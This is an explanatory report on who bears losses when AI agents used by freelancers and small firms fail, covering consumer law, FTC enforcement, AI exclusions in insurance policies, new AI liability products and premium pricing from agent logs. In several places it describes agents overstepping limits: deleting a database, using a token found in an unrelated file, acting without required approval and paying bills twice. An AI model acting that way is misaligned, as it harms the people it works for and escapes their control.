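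The Product Liability Directive can cover damage to a laptop that someone uses for both work and private life, because it excludes only property used exclusively for professional purposes. It does not cover the loss of data used for both. If a defective agent deletes a freelancer's photographs, the claim may depend on whether some of them were also in the freelancer's portfolio.

Under American payment law, protection depends instead on the type of bank account. Regulation E covers accounts opened mainly for personal, family or household purposes, so a freelancer who pays a client's bill from a personal account may have rights that a business account would not give. If an agent has access to the account, the freelancer still faces the same authorisation problem as the traveller with the $520 hotel room. Separate accounts for work and home would settle which rules apply, but they would not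 give the work account any more protection.

### What the Federal Trade Commission can do

The Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair and deceptive business practices, and the agency that enforces it treats small businesses as consumers. The federal district court for the Northern District of Illinois accepted this reading in *Federal Trade Commission v. IFC Credit Corp* (2008), the first decision to address the question directly.

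The facts resemble those of a bad software subscription. NorVergence promised small businesses, churches and charities large savings on their phone bills if they rented the Matrix, an ordinary connection box. Each box cost NorVergence at most $1,300, while the five-year rental could reach $120,000. NorVergence sold about 800 of these contracts to IFC, a finance company, and then went bankrupt. The contracts obliged customers to pay whatever happened, so IFC kept demanding payment for the useless boxes. It also sued many customers in distant courts.

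IFC argued that only people who buy for household use are consumers. Judge Jeffrey Cole disagreed, partly because courts then had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2024, but Cole also relied on the Act's text and history, and a later court followed him, according to the law firm Severson & Werson. The FTC eventually settled the case and secured an order covering finance contracts of up to $250,000, a type common among small businesses.

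A small firm can't sue under the Act, so it depends on the agency to bring a case. The Act also covers some agent failures much more clearly than others. A vendor that advertised error-free tax returns without evidence would be an obvious target, but one that warned of mistakes and whose agent then deducted an invoice twice probably would not. To call a practice unfair, the agency must show that it causes substantial harm, that customers could not reasonably avoid the harm, and that no benefits outweigh it. The vendor would argue that the bookkeeper could have checked the return.

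Winning a case doesn't always recover the money buyers lost. The FTC accused Air AI of misleading small-business buyers and settled the case with an $18 million judgment. The agency suspended all but $50,000 of the judgment because the company and its owners couldn't pay. If buyers lost $18 million in total and the agency divided the $50,000 in proportion to their losses, someone who had lost $250,000 would get back about $694.

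State officials may fill part of the gap. New York's FAIR Business Practices Act took effect on 17 February 2026. The attorney general can now act against unfair and abusive practices as well as deceptive ones, and no longer has to show that they were aimed at consumers, according to Arnold & Porter's *New York Enacts FAIR Business Practices Act, Expanding State Enforcement Power* (2026). The Act also expressly recognises harm to small businesses (Venable, *New York Broadens Attorney General Authority and Embraces Enforcement-Driven Regulation*, 2025). Legislators removed a provision in an earlier version that would have let private parties sue over unfair and abusive practices too (HSF Kramer, 2026). A New York bookkeeper who thinks a vendor's liability cap is unfair but not deceptive must therefore persuade the attorney general to act.

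### Should the smallest firms have consumers' rights?

The case for extending consumer rights to freelancers is that they have no more bargaining power than private customers. Both pay the same $20 and accept the same terms, and neither can afford a lawyer to dispute them. British payment rules already give businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of up to €2 million much the same protection as consumers. In 2005, the law reform commissions for England and Wales and for Scotland recommended protecting firms with nine or fewer staff from unfair standard terms, but the government has not enacted the proposal.

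Any such rule needs a boundary between small and large firms, but a vendor can't tell from an email address and a card number how many people work at a firm. Australia's test can also give odd results. A trading company with 90 employees and a turnover of A$500 million counts as small, because it needs to meet only one of the two conditions. A vendor can avoid sorting its customers by offering everyone terms that comply with the rule, but it would then give large firms protection they could have bargained for themselves.

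Higher prices are a more serious problem. To cover the bookkeeper's residual risk of $370 a year, a vendor would need to raise the price of the $20 plan to at least $51 a month or remove tax filing from it. The bookkeeper already bears the $370 on average and might be glad to pay it in regular instalments, but subscribers who use the plan for safer work would have to pay more too. AI subscriptions are still sold in Australia, which has wider rules, but this is weak evidence that the rules are cheap for vendors, because they cost little until somebody enforces them.

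If the law treated the bookkeeper as a consumer in every contract, clients such as the restorer could lose the rights they have against a business. Lawmakers can avoid this by basing protection on the person's role in each contract, so that the bookkeeper is protected when buying the agent but responsible when selling the tax return. Rules against unfair terms also apply to the bookkeeper's own contracts. In Australia, a term capping the bookkeeper's liability to the restorer at A$500 may be void, because the restorer runs a small business too.

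That would leave the bookkeeper worse off if the vendor's cap still applied, for example because foreign law governed the subscription. If the bookkeeper could recover a fair share from the vendor, the restorer would also benefit, because his claim is worth only as much as the bookkeeper can pay.

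## Which AI losses will business insurers cover?

A bookkeeper with modest savings can pay a client's claim if an insurer covers it. Small American businesses commonly buy three kinds of policy. General liability insurance covers other people's claims for injury, property damage, or "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel and copyright infringement in an advertisement. Professional liability insurance, or errors and omissions (E&O), covers clients' financial losses from mistakes in the policyholder's work. Cyber insurance covers the policyholder's own costs after an attack on its computers, such as restoring data, and claims from people whose data leaked. Many cyber policies also cover breakdowns that no attacker caused.

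Suppose the bookkeeper's agent fails three times in one year. It deletes the client database, which costs $3,000 to restore and $2,000 in lost fees. It pays a $4,000 bill twice, and the supplier goes bankrupt before refunding the second payment. It also files an incorrect tax return for the furniture restorer, who claims $2,500 from the bookkeeper. The bookkeeper would turn to the cyber policy for the database and the professional policy for the tax return. The mistaken payment may not be covered by any of the policies, because nobody stole the money and no client lost any.

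### Policies that do not mention AI

Insurers wrote most of today's policies before businesses used much generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. The industry generally accepts that these policies cover AI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. But a loss still has to fit the policy's ordinary terms.

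Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's guide for policyholders, explains that coverage usually depends more on the legal nature of a claim than on the technology behind it. If the restorer complains of careless work, he has a professional liability (E&O) claim. If he complains that the agent sent his bank details to a stranger, the cyber policy is more likely to cover it. The insurer Chubb accepts that wrong advice from an AI model may still be an E&O loss. So a bookkeeper whose professional policy doesn't mention AI has a reasonable chance of getting the insurer to pay the restorer's $2,500.

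Coverage for a deleted database is less clear. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) says cyber or property policies may cover income lost when an AI system fails, and gives the example of a logistics platform. Much depends on what kind of event the policy requires before it pays. In 2024, the cyber insurer Coalition added wording for computer security failures caused by AI. An agent that deletes a database with its own valid login may not have breached any security. It would be easier to argue that the PocketOS deletion involved a breach, since the agent used a token it had found in an unrelated file.

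Coalition's 2024 policy wording also covered money sent on a fraudulent instruction, including one that used a deepfake. That coverage doesn't apply when an AI agent pays a bill twice by mistake, because no fraud is involved.

*Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported in September that most insurers' policy wording still did not mention AI, which could leave claims in dispute. A small firm may need the money before such a dispute ends. Fenwick suggests that companies consider setting up their own insurer, called a captive, to pay for losses that none of their policies cover. A large firm can do this, but the bookkeeper would have to cover such losses from savings.

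### What the new exclusions remove

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard forms that American insurers can use in their policies. In July 2025, it published forms that exclude generative AI, with a January 2026 edition date. Big “I”'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a guide for independent insurance agents, describes three versions, all optional.

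| Form | Policy it changes | Claims it removes if they arise from generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products and finished work | Bodily injury and property damage |

Suppose the restorer follows an agent's bad advice about which glue to use on an antique chair, and the chair later collapses under a customer. CG 40 47 would remove his cover for her injury. CG 40 48 would leave that cover in place, but he would have no cover if the agent put another firm's photograph in his brochure. If he had a separate policy for finished work, CG 35 08 would exclude the injury from that policy.

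The forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system, trained on data, that can create content or responses. An agent built on a language model almost certainly meets this definition, even if its last action was a payment. Some insurers write their own definitions, and these increasingly mention autonomous agents, according to Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

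A business could lose cover for a claim even if AI played only a small part in the work. In *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, Rosanes gives the example of a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. If the estimate contributes to a later injury, the CG 40 47 exclusion could remove cover for the whole claim.

Yet the bookkeeper loses very little coverage to these forms, because general liability insurance probably wouldn't have paid for any of the three failures before 2026 either. The standard policy doesn't count electronic data as tangible property, the duplicate payment harmed nobody else, and the restorer's penalty was a purely financial loss.

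W.R. Berkley, a large American insurer, has written a much broader exclusion for policies covering professional liability, company directors and people who manage benefit plans. It removes claims based on "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) adds that the exclusion also applies when a policyholder fails to notice that somebody else's material came from AI. If the bookkeeper's professional policy had this wording, it would almost certainly not cover the restorer's claim. It might also not cover a claim over a return that the bookkeeper prepared by hand, if the error came from an invoice written by a supplier's AI.

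### An approved exclusion may never reach a policy

American insurers generally file new policy wording with state regulators before using it. The Information, a technology news outlet, reported on 23 April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80% of requests to exclude AI losses from corporate policies. CSIS and PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* repeat this figure, and the PYMNTS article adds that Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most requests. Both rely on The Information, so neither is independent evidence for the figure.

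Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings, gave a much lower approval rate of just over 41% for filings up to 21 April, with outright refusals below 1%. The rest were presumably pending or had another status. If so, regulators had approved more than 97% of the filings they had decided. The two counts agree that refusals were rare, but neither shows how closely regulators read the wording. In some states, a form counts as approved if the regulator doesn't reject it in time. Regulators who did object often said the wording was too broad or did not properly define generative AI.

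The most detailed count of AI exclusions comes from Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors. Rosanes reports that the company found 4,078 state-level records of these exclusions up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. Nearly all the records (3,955) concerned types of insurance that contractors and small businesses commonly carry, including professional liability. The count leaves out "non-admitted" insurers, which can sell policies in a state without being licensed there or having the state approve the wording.

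None of these figures is a count of policies. An insurer that files one form in forty states creates forty records, even if it hasn't added the form to any customer's policy. The Big “I” calls such filings a "back-pocket tool". An insurer may keep the form for customers it considers risky, or never use it. In Insuraviews' data, just seven insurers made more than 60% of the AI filings. About 40% of the AI exclusions were for umbrella and excess insurance, which pays after another policy reaches its limit, so those exclusions don't affect a freelancer who has never bought such insurance.

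No one has published a figure for how many small-business policies contain an AI exclusion. Joe Lam, the Verisk vice president who helped write the standard exclusion forms, did not know in July how many insurers had adopted them. George Lewin-Smith predicted that 95% of insurers would use them immediately, but he co-founded Testudo, which sells cover for the losses the forms exclude. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, also expects rapid adoption, though she thinks competition may discourage some insurers because a policy that excludes something every customer uses is harder to sell.

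*Small business AI ad use surges, but coverage and compliance lag behind* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that 60% of small-business owners lack advertising liability cover. If their AI agent copies a photograph, these owners will pay for it themselves, whether or not insurers apply the CG 40 48 exclusion.

Those who do have insurance may not notice a change in their cover. Large construction companies employ risk managers who follow the filings, according to Trades Coverage, while a small contractor depends on a broker. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* warns that a new exclusion can also put a contractor in breach of a building contract, because many of these contracts require general liability insurance and assume it has the usual scope. The breach can go unnoticed until there is a claim.

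### What courts might do with the exclusions

As of July 2026, McMullin knew of no leading case on how courts would interpret AI exclusions. Insurers may not have refused many claims yet. In October, John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

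Under general principles of insurance law, an insurer may have to defend an entire lawsuit if the policy could cover any part of it, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*. If the injured customer blames both the glue and a cracked leg that the restorer should have spotted, the insurer might have to pay for the restorer's lawyer even though an agent chose the glue. This would help the restorer a lot, because a lawyer can easily cost more than the claim.

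Courts also dislike exclusions that leave a policy covering almost nothing. This could help a bookkeeper who uses AI for every return and whose professional policy has Berkley's wording. The insurer would answer that the policy still covers returns prepared without AI, and no court has settled the question.

### Three new products for small firms

Some insurers have started to sell "affirmative" cover, meaning the policy states that it pays for certain AI losses. HSB, Cowbell and Coalition have each announced quite different forms of this cover for small firms in the past nine months.

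HSB announced its AI liability insurance in March 2026. The insurance restores roughly what CG 40 47 removes. HSB sells it only through other insurers, which add it to their own business policies, subject to regulators' approval. The Trades Coverage report found no licensed, standalone product that replaces the excluded cover for contractors, but a contractor whose insurer works with HSB may be able to add it back to their policy. According to Jones in *HSB Announces AI Liability Insurance for Small to Midsized Businesses*, partner insurers can approve limits of up to $100,000 themselves, and the cover includes the cost of defending a claim.

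Cowbell's policy, announced in November, is a separate contract for businesses that let agents act for them. It is triggered by an "AI Incident", which includes an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval, producing inaccurate output or failing to stay within set controls, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). The policy becomes available on 1 January 2027. Cowbell will sell it on a non-admitted basis, according to Bacudo's *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (2026). If a non-admitted insurer fails, customers usually can't claim from the state fund that protects the policyholders of licensed insurers.

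In December, Coalition announced additions to its existing cyber and professional policies. According to Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026), the additions confirm cover for businesses that use AI in technology, media and professional services. Coalition also offers two versions of cover for breaches of AI regulations. The version for larger organisations pays for legal defence, penalties and settlements. The version for small and mid-sized firms covers penalties for failing to disclose AI use, such as not telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot.

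| | HSB | Cowbell | Coalition |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must happen | Someone claims for injury, property damage or advertising injury from the firm's use of AI | An "AI Incident" | An event covered by the policy, now with wording that names AI |
| The firm's own losses | None | Investigation, correcting output, unrecovered payments, runaway usage charges, charges run up by thieves | Usage charges run up by thieves, plus whatever the main policy covers |
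| Claims by others | Injury, property damage, libel, privacy, copyright | Injury, property damage, copyright, trademarks, discrimination | Errors in technology and professional services, media claims, some regulatory penalties |
| Limit | Partner insurers can approve up to $100,000 | Not announced | Not announced |
| Price | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| How to buy it | As part of another insurer's business policy | Through wholesale brokers | As an addition to a Coalition policy |

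The descriptions of all three come mainly from the insurers' announcements, which customers can't enforce. Many claims will depend on the definitions and exclusions in the policies.

### The database, the payment and the tax return

HSB's cover would pay nothing for the deleted database because it covers only claims by other people. HSB's examples are a customer hit by a cleaning robot, belongings soaked by a sprinkler and a copyright complaint. Cowbell's policy is a better match. It counts an agent deleting records without authority as an "AI Incident", and Cowbell mentions investigating such events and restoring operations, so the $3,000 repair bill would probably qualify. The $2,000 in lost fees is less certain because Cowbell's published list has no item for lost income. Coalition's new additions don't address this case, so the bookkeeper would have to argue for coverage under the cyber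 policy's ordinary terms.

Cowbell again offers the most cover for the duplicate payment. Its policy covers unrecovered money lost through manipulation, unapproved actions or failed controls. In one of its examples, which closely resembles the bookkeeper's case, an agent misreads approval records and pays bills twice, and a supplier then goes into liquidation with some of the money. The $4,000 would therefore seem to qualify, unless the bookkeeper had approved the second payment. The insurer could then say that the control had worked and that the mistake was the bookkeeper's. Anthropic's coding study found that people approve most of the dangerous commands an agent shows them, so many real losses could go uncovered for this reason.

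HSB's cover excludes the duplicate payment for the same reason it excludes the database, and Coalition's additions cover it only if fraud was involved. Coalition and Cowbell both cover AI usage charges if a thief uses the firm's account, but only Cowbell lists charges from a firm's own agent getting stuck in a loop.

The wrong tax return also falls outside HSB's cover, because a tax penalty is neither an injury nor damage to property. Coalition's addition to its professional policy looks more useful to a bookkeeper, because its wording covers professional services performed with AI. Under a policy that doesn't mention AI, the bookkeeper might have to argue that such work is covered.

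Cowbell gives a nearly identical example, in which an agent uses outdated tax rates and files clients' returns without review, and the clients demand that the bookkeeping firm repay their penalties and interest. But Insurance Journal's list of claims that Cowbell's policy may cover includes injury, property damage, discrimination and intellectual property, but not a client's purely financial loss. The policy may well cover such a loss, since the announcement describes its lists as incomplete. A bookkeeper who wants the policy mainly to cover tax returns should still get written confirmation before paying for it.

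Even good cover pays only part of a small claim. If the professional policy has a $1,000 deductible, the amount the policyholder pays before the insurer contributes, the insurer would pay $1,500 of the restorer's $2,500. The bookkeeper would still lose $2,200, made up of the deductible and $1,200 worth of time spent checking other returns, compared with $3,700 uninsured.

Insurance helps much more if the agent makes the same mistake for all forty clients. Their claims of $2,500 each would total $100,000. Many professional policies treat claims with one cause as a single claim, so the bookkeeper would pay one $1,000 deductible and the insurer would pay $99,000, provided the limit was high enough. If the policy treated them as forty separate claims, the bookkeeper would pay $40,000 and the insurer $60,000. Few freelancers would think to ask how a policy counts related claims when they buy it.

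### What freelancers and individuals can buy

For most freelancers, the realistic choice is a professional liability policy that explicitly covers AI, or at least doesn't exclude it. Counterpart, which sells insurance to small businesses, extended its wording that explicitly covers AI across its professional liability products in November 2025. It was responding to policies with exclusions that included inaccurate recommendations from AI.

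Munich Re and several start-ups also sell separate AI policies. PYMNTS, again relying on The Information, reports limits of $2 million to $50 million and yearly premiums that start at a few hundred dollars. Those figures cover businesses of very different sizes, so a freelancer can't work out from them what a $2 million policy would cost. Testudo's policy covers financial losses that negligent AI errors cause to other people, the kind of loss the restorer suffered. Testudo designed it for businesses that use other companies' AI and won't insure those that customise a model to make their own system. A freelance developer who adapts models for clients would need a technology E&O policy instead.

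The three newer products may be harder for a freelancer to get. HSB's requires a business policy from one of its partners, and Coalition's requires a Coalition policy. Cowbell's is for small and medium-sized businesses, and its announcement does not give a minimum size. Cowbell judges applicants partly by how they monitor their agents and what controls they have, and someone who works alone will usually have less to show. Larger companies have had more to choose from. In April, Cowbell (2026) announced a cyber policy with explicit AI cover and limits of up to $10 million for organisations with yearly revenue of $250 million to $1 billion.

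People who use agents only at home have even fewer options, since all the products above are for businesses. The Big “I” reports that some American insurers let homeowners add cover for cyber-attacks, extortion and online fraud. The traveller whose agent booked the $520 hotel room couldn't claim on that cover, because there was no attacker and no fraud. American Express's promised protection for agent errors would suit that loss better, but it isn't insurance that the traveller can buy.

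In certain states, some home policies now also exclude "personal injury" claims, which include libel, over AI-generated content. If a household agent posted a review falsely accusing a plumber of theft, a homeowner with this exclusion might have to pay the plumber without the insurer's help.

### Exclude, include or sell separately

Lam defends exclusions by arguing that an insurer needs to know what it is covering for the premium it collects. Otherwise, he says, it might refuse to insure the customer at all. Exclusions may also suit a business that barely uses AI and would rather not help pay for losses caused by other people's agents.

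AIG, a large insurer, told Illinois regulators that generative AI was a broad technology and that claims would probably increase, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. American lawsuits involving generative AI rose by 978% from 2021 to 2025, according to Testudo figures reported by Carrier Management. McMullin says most of these lawsuits concern matters such as copyright, privacy, discrimination and statements to investors. Insurers can therefore learn little from the increase about how often a bookkeeping agent files a wrong return.

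Insurers have a better argument when they warn that one faulty model could harm thousands of customers at once. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge* quotes a warning about this "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". Pooling protects an insurer from such an event no better than it protects the large firm in the earlier example. But an insurer can exclude just these events, as Chubb has done by agreeing to cover some AI incidents but not any event that could cause widespread losses. The bookkeeper would then be covered for an ordinary wrong return, but not for one caused by a faulty update that affected everybody. This gap matters because a small user is most likely to suffer several failures after a bad update, but a blanket exclusion leaves both cases uncovered.

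Marsh argues that broad exclusions will create confusion. Nick Studer, who runs its risk business, says AI often just changes an existing risk and that nobody will be able to separate AI from the other causes of a loss. The bookkeeper's case supports him. The client sent an invoice twice, the agent deducted it twice, and a reasonable check might have missed the error. A professional policy that covers human mistakes but not AI ones would turn the restorer's simple complaint into an argument about which of these caused the loss. Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in policies that pay, but the problem it describes is still real.

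Insurers willing to cover AI disagree about which policies should cover it. Michael Phillips of Coalition wants existing cyber and technology policies to name AI explicitly, rather than leave it unmentioned or move it to separate policies. This avoids cases where two insurers each think the other should pay. But it helps only people who already have the right policy, and explicit wording can be narrow. Fenwick warns that a list of covered situations may exclude anything not on it. For example, Tom's Hardware reports that the insurer QBE agreed to cover fines under the EU's AI Act up to 2.5% of the policy's limit, or $25,000 on a $1 million policy.

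Cowbell argues for a separate policy because an agent can cause losses to a business and claims from that business's customers at the same time. But Cowbell's *Affirmative AI Incident Coverage* promotes explicit AI wording inside the cyber policy it sells to larger companies. Cowbell makes money from both, so its choice of which to offer is weak evidence about which is better.

Coverage may depend on the type of loss. Professional liability insurance already pays for wrong work, and a sentence about AI is enough to keep the restorer's claim covered. Older policies had no obvious place for a bill that an agent pays twice by mistake, so insurers have to write new cover for it, in a separate policy or an existing one. A bookkeeper who can afford only one policy should probably start with professional liability, because a duplicate payment costs $4,000, while one mistake repeated in forty tax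 returns could cost $100,000.

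## What makes cover for small users hard to price, and does it make agents safer?

An insurance premium has to cover the expected claims and the insurer's costs, such as assessing the customer, paying the broker and handling claims. An insurer's loss ratio is the share of premiums it pays out in claims. At a loss ratio of 60%, a policy with expected claims of $600 costs $1,000.

Some of these costs are nearly as high for a small policy as for a big one. Suppose an insurer spends $600 assessing a freelancer's use of agents and $10,000 assessing a large firm's, and that commission, claims handling and profit take 15% of every premium. If the expected claims are $1,500 for the freelancer and $150,000 for the firm, the premiums are

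- freelancer: ($1,500 + $600) ÷ 0.85 = $2,471
- large firm: ($150,000 + $10,000) ÷ 0.85 = $188,235.

On average, the freelancer gets back 61 cents in claims for each dollar of premium and the firm gets 80 cents, although the insurer examined the firm far more closely.

### A rare large loss and a frequent small one

Paying more than the expected loss for cover can still make sense if the loss would be ruinous. Suppose a freelancer has $40,000 of savings and a relative risk aversion of 3, a little more cautious than the freelancer in the earlier example. Her utility is proportional to −1/wealth², so losing a dollar hurts her more when she has less money.

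She first faces a 5% chance each year of losing $30,000, perhaps because her agent could repeat one mistake for every client. The most she would pay for full cover, P, leaves her exactly as well off with the policy as without it. In thousands of dollars:

1 ÷ (40 − P)² = 0.95 ÷ 40² + 0.05 ÷ 10² = 0.00109375

This gives 40 − P = 30.24, so she would pay up to about $9,760. (The Arrow–Pratt approximation would give only about $3,100, because it fails for losses this large.)

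Now suppose she instead faces a 40% chance of losing $2,000:

1 ÷ (40 − P)² = 0.60 ÷ 40² + 0.40 ÷ 38² = 0.00065201

She would pay at most about $837, which is $37 more than the expected loss.

| | Rare large loss | Frequent small loss |
|---|---|---|
| Chance in a year | 5% | 40% |
| Size of loss | $30,000 | $2,000 |
| Expected loss | $1,500 | $800 |
| Most she would pay | $9,760 | $837 |
| Premium at a 60% loss ratio | $2,500 | $1,333 |

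The insurer can sell her only the first policy. To sell her the second, it would have to pay out about 96% of its premiums in claims, which would leave almost nothing for its costs. Insurance suits rare, large losses, and she would do better to set aside $2,000 for the frequent, small ones.

The $9,760 figure applies only if she would have to pay the whole $30,000 and the insurer would certainly pay the claim. She would offer less if she expected to declare bankruptcy, or if the policy's wording could be disputed.

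### What businesses told the insurers' association

*Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025) reports a survey of 600 people with a say in their organisation's insurance, 100 each from China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% saw a need for cover against the risks of generative AI, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums to get it. The Geneva Association, whose members are chief executives of insurance companies, commissioned the survey in February 2025.

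Fewer than 40% of firms with up to 20 employees would pay at least 10% extra, compared with over 70% of firms with more than 50. No size band, from that smallest group to firms with more than 1,000 employees, made up more than 27% of the sample, so the overall result mostly reflects firms far larger than a freelancer's. The sample also included only organisations that already used generative AI and had bought or renewed insurance in the past three years, which excludes the many small users who have no business insurance.

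Even a firm willing to pay 10% more for insurance may not be offering enough. If the freelancer's existing insurance costs $1,000 a year, 10% is $100, but the policy in the example costs $2,500. Jia and colleagues call the stated willingness to pay surprisingly high and advise caution. Consistent with the calculation above, they found that firms that had suffered severe failures wanted insurance more, while frequent minor failures did not necessarily increase demand.

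### Little history, and out of date

Insurers usually estimate risk from past claims, but agents have produced few so far. To measure a 5% yearly risk to within one percentage point, an insurer needs a year of records from about 1,800 customers. Trout and colleagues add that public incident databases rarely give losses in dollars and that many lawsuits end in private settlements.

The agents may also change before the insurer has collected its data. Trout and colleagues cite research finding that the length of task agents can complete alone doubles about every four months. At that rate, agents that could complete a one-hour task at the start of a one-year policy could complete an eight-hour task by its end. A customer may also use the agent more during the policy. A bookkeeper who tries an agent on five tax returns in January may use it for all forty by autumn, while the premium stays the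 same.

Not all of these changes make insurance more expensive. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, estimated that recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while use grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that the data are noisy, and they think the worst losses are growing as people give AI more important work. An insurer that relied on claims from 2023 might therefore overestimate how often agents fail and underestimate how much the worst failures cost.

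Trout and colleagues would have insurers test agents instead of waiting for claims. Trial runs of ordinary tasks would show how often an agent fails, and deliberate attempts to break it would show how bad a failure could get. The results would go into a formula:

premium = severity × probability × use × system × sector × shared-failure loading ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Suppose a failure costs $30,000, the chance of one is 0.05% per task, and the freelancer gives the agent 100 tasks a year, for an expected loss of $1,500. If good safeguards take off 20%, her line of work adds 20%, the allowance for shared failures adds 30% and the profit margin is 10%, the premium is

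$1,500 × 0.8 × 1.2 × 1.3 ÷ 0.9 = $2,080.

The formula has no separate term for the cost of assessing the customer. Adding the $600 from the earlier example would raise this premium by nearly a third but would barely change a large firm's premium.

Insurers have priced new technology with very little data before. By the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years, while a government report of the time estimated one per 20,000. A later study found the insurers' figure roughly right. But they could afford to send engineers to every power plant. For small users, the nearest equivalent is to test a product that many of them share. A $50,000 test of a bookkeeping agent costs $5 per bookkeeper if 10,000 use it, but it can't show which of them check the returns before filing.

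### One fault and thousands of claims

An insurer can cheaply assess customers as a group if they use the same product, but their agents can also fail at the same time. Trout and colleagues cite figures in which three model providers, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, account for over 80% of deployments.

Suppose 10,000 freelancers buy the $2,500 policy. In 19 years out of 20, each has a 4% chance of the $30,000 loss, but in the other year a faulty update raises this to 24%. The average chance over the 20 years is still 5%. In an ordinary year, the insurer spends $1,000 per customer on its own costs and $1,200 on claims, and keeps $300. In the bad year, claims average $7,200 per customer and the insurer loses $5,700 on each, or $57 million in total. It needs 19 ordinary years to save that much, and the bad year may come before then.

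Finding more customers would not solve this, just as growth did little to help the large firm in the earlier example. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, prove that as the number of customers grows, the variance of the average claim approaches

q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)²,

where q is the chance of a shared failure and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average claims with and without one. In the example, the standard deviation is √(0.05 × 0.95) × $6,000 = $1,308 per customer, whether the insurer has ten thousand customers or ten million.

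The insurer could raise capital to survive the bad year. If investors wanted a 10% yearly return on $5,700 per customer, the premium would rise by $570 to $3,070. The freelancer would pay up to $9,760, so shared failures make the policy more expensive but still worth buying, as long as someone will supply the capital. Cyber insurers already pass about half of their premiums to reinsurers, which insure insurers.

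Excluding such losses is cheaper. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers, for now, exclude losses from failures of the underlying model, including outages and hallucinations. For a bookkeeper, this could remove much of the protection the policy was bought for. If an agent invents a deduction, the insurer can blame the model and refuse the claim. The insurer would normally have to prove that the model was at fault, and Trout and colleagues warn that without proper logs it often can't tell a model failure from an incorrect setting. The bookkeeper might therefore still be paid, but only after a dispute.

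### Careful customers pay for careless ones

A freelancer knows whether she reads her agent's work before sending it to a client, but her insurer usually doesn't. Suppose half of the customers are careful and have a 2% chance of losing $30,000, while the careless half have an 8% chance. An insurer that pays out 60% of its premiums in claims should charge the careful customers $1,000 and the careless ones $4,000. If it can't tell them apart, it has to charge everyone $2,500.

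By the same calculation, a careful freelancer with $40,000 of savings would pay up to about $4,920, so she buys the policy and overpays. A careful freelancer with $80,000 would pay only about $1,220, so she goes without insurance, although she would have accepted an accurate price. In what economists call adverse selection, the premium rises towards $4,000 as careful people leave. A careless freelancer with $80,000 would still pay that, since her limit is about $4,570.

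In the Geneva Association's survey, demand for cover was higher among firms that used generative AI more often and among those with severe past failures. Jia and colleagues warn that these customers are the most likely to cost insurers money.

### Pricing from an agent's activity log

An insurer could tell customers apart by looking at what their agents do. Xu and colleagues price each job based on who the customer is, what the task is, and the agent's log of its actions.

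Their software first sorts the actions in a log into types, such as reading, sending a message, moving money or deleting. It then scores each action:

action score = irreversibility × weighted sum of scope, uncertainty, timing and attribution.

Scope means how much the action affects, and attribution means how clearly the log would link a loss to the agent. Reading a file scores zero because its irreversibility is zero. The job's score gives 60% weight to the average score of all its actions and 40% to the average of the riskiest fifth, so that many harmless steps don't obscure a dangerous one. A formula converts this score into a chance of failure, and the expected claim is calculated from that chance, the customer's assets, the deductible and the policy limit.

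In one worked example, an agent repairs some code and then changes a live customer database. Eight of its ten actions only read files or run checks, but changing the database raises the estimated chance of failure from about 6% to 23%. The final estimate is 22%, so with $29,200 at stake, the expected loss is $6,453. The premium is $12,324. Few people would pay that to insure a single job when they could make a backup first.

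The main result comes from 25,000 simulated jobs, where a single flat price for everyone missed the expected loss by $17,700 on average and prices based on logs missed it by $569. But the simulation generated the actions' scores from each job's true chance of failure, with only small random errors, so the logs were bound to be informative. The method did much worse in a separate check on 5,000 real records of coding agents. Given one failed job and one successful job, it would rate the failed one as riskier about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

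Xu and colleagues also used 1,000 real coding records to test when a person should step in. Reviewing the 19% of jobs where the expected saving exceeded the cost of review cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Accurate premiums alone didn't prevent any losses. The researchers set the loss amounts using their own rules because no insurer has published enough real claims. The same rules also helped decide which jobs to review. An expert accepted 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are sensible but can't confirm the dollar amounts.

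Better information did not keep the simulated insurer solvent either. Premiums that included an extra charge for rare large losses covered claims and costs in 24% of simulated periods. A higher charge raised this to 80% but also drove customers away.

### Can a freelancer supply the logs?

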